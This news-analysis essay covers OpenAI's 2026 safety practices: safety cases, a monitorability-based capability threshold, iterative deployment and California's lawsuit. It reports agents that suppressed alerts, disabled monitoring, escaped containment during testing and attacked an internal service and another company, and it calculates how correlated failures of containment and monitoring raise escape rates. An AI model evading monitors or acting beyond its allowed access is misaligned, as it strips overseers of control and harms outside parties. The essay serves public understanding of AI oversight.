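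These protections help most if they fail independently. Suppose a model makes 100 serious attempts to escape during a training run. Containment stops 99% of them, and monitoring catches 95% of the rest in time. The run would then average 0.05 escapes (100 × 0.01 × 0.05), or one every 20 runs. But if every attempt that gets past containment also disables the monitor, the average rises to one escape per run. A safety case that treated the two protections as independent would underestimate the escape rate by a factor of 20.

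This danger is realistic. OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Altman accepts that the model's own good behaviour isn't enough protection either. Mint quotes him as saying "We have not solved alignment", and he said he gets nervous when he hears that people at other laboratories think they have solved it well enough to keep training.

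OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider process with stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

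On 16 November, OpenAI also invited more outsiders in, announcing that researchers from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations would independently evaluate its models. Outside testing had already proved useful in October, when outsiders found weaknesses after two months of repairs. But invited evaluators still depend on the company for access. OpenAI, for example, set the dates for METR's investigation.

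### A threshold everyone can see

OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, applied similar reasoning to the whole industry, calling for developers to prove their safeguards before each capability threshold. OpenAI wanted the limits on superintelligence to change as safety techniques improved. It argued that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

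OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably people and automated monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. To measure capability, it suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

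perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, a model that gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable. Better software around the same model sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but it would not change the model's perplexity. This is a good reason to use other tests as well, as OpenAI proposed.

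Diario TI also points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal that relied on legislation. It would let public agencies or licensed testers block training or deployment, and would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

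OpenAI wanted shared standards because its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and it couldn't tell whether other labs were taking similar care. This is a strong argument for common rules and for enforcing them. If rivals can ignore a standard without consequences, the company that follows it still loses time and has to guess what the others are doing.

### Altman's defence and California's lawsuit

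Altman still defended iterative deployment. On 18 November, the same day OpenAI described its three stages, he said at The New York Times' DealBook Summit that the incidents were part of a learning process and that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe. *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays these remarks from the newspaper's report.

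Altman's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice if facing reality means releasing models, because OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release and was keeping frontier models off the internet while it trained them. The claim is more reasonable if facing reality includes internal tests and simulated attacks. But then it no longer gives OpenAI a reason to release a model early, because a laboratory that never released anything could also learn by testing its models and being honest about the results.

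Altman also told the audience that this was a time for more caution, and that it would be very bad if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to TheWrap. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. He called the need to think about safety, security and alignment a huge cultural shift for the whole industry. OpenAI's 2018 Charter was already about safety, so he may have meant that this had become a job for most engineers rather than for specialists.

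California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had described OpenAI's culture more harshly two days earlier, when he sued the company in San Francisco. He alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or many people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

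California's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 for each defendant if the court counted 80 incidents once each, which is a tiny sum for OpenAI. Court orders to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct could matter much more.

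OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

OpenAI's own account gives Bonta some support. The company resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had compromised an internal service, and it ran the tests without monitors it already used elsewhere. It might have done both because it was in a hurry, or because it thought of testing as the cautious part of its work, since it wasn't releasing anything. If laboratories with slower, more guarded release policies had similar failures, OpenAI's culture would explain less of what happened.

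### Replaced, narrowed or extended?

By July 2026, OpenAI had extended "iterative deployment" to include internal trials. Its staff use a new model on a small scale, look for failures, correct them and widen access, sometimes with a model the public may never use. The change makes sense because an agent can affect people outside the company long before it becomes a product.

OpenAI has also narrowed what it expects to learn from public release. In 2025, Brundage complained that people who wanted to delay a model would have to prove it was dangerous. OpenAI now asks its staff to argue that a major training run is safe before starting it, and requires a review before a model reaches more people. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up whatever it could have learned from public use of the model.

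But OpenAI has not replaced the doctrine. Altman still defends it, and the company expects to revise its safety-case guidelines as it learns from using them. The doctrine also always left some room for waiting for evidence. In *Our principles*, Altman expects periods when developers must solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In 2026, OpenAI began to do this for training as well as release, mostly after its agents had attacked another company.

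Altman told Fortune that he would be willing to make a decision "extremely against" investors' financial interest for the good of humanity. The pauses in August and September delayed valuable work, but each came after an escape, and GPT-6.1 Astra had already failed its tests. OpenAI would face a harder test if the safety case for a profitable training run were too weak, a competitor were close behind, and there were no accident to force it to stop.
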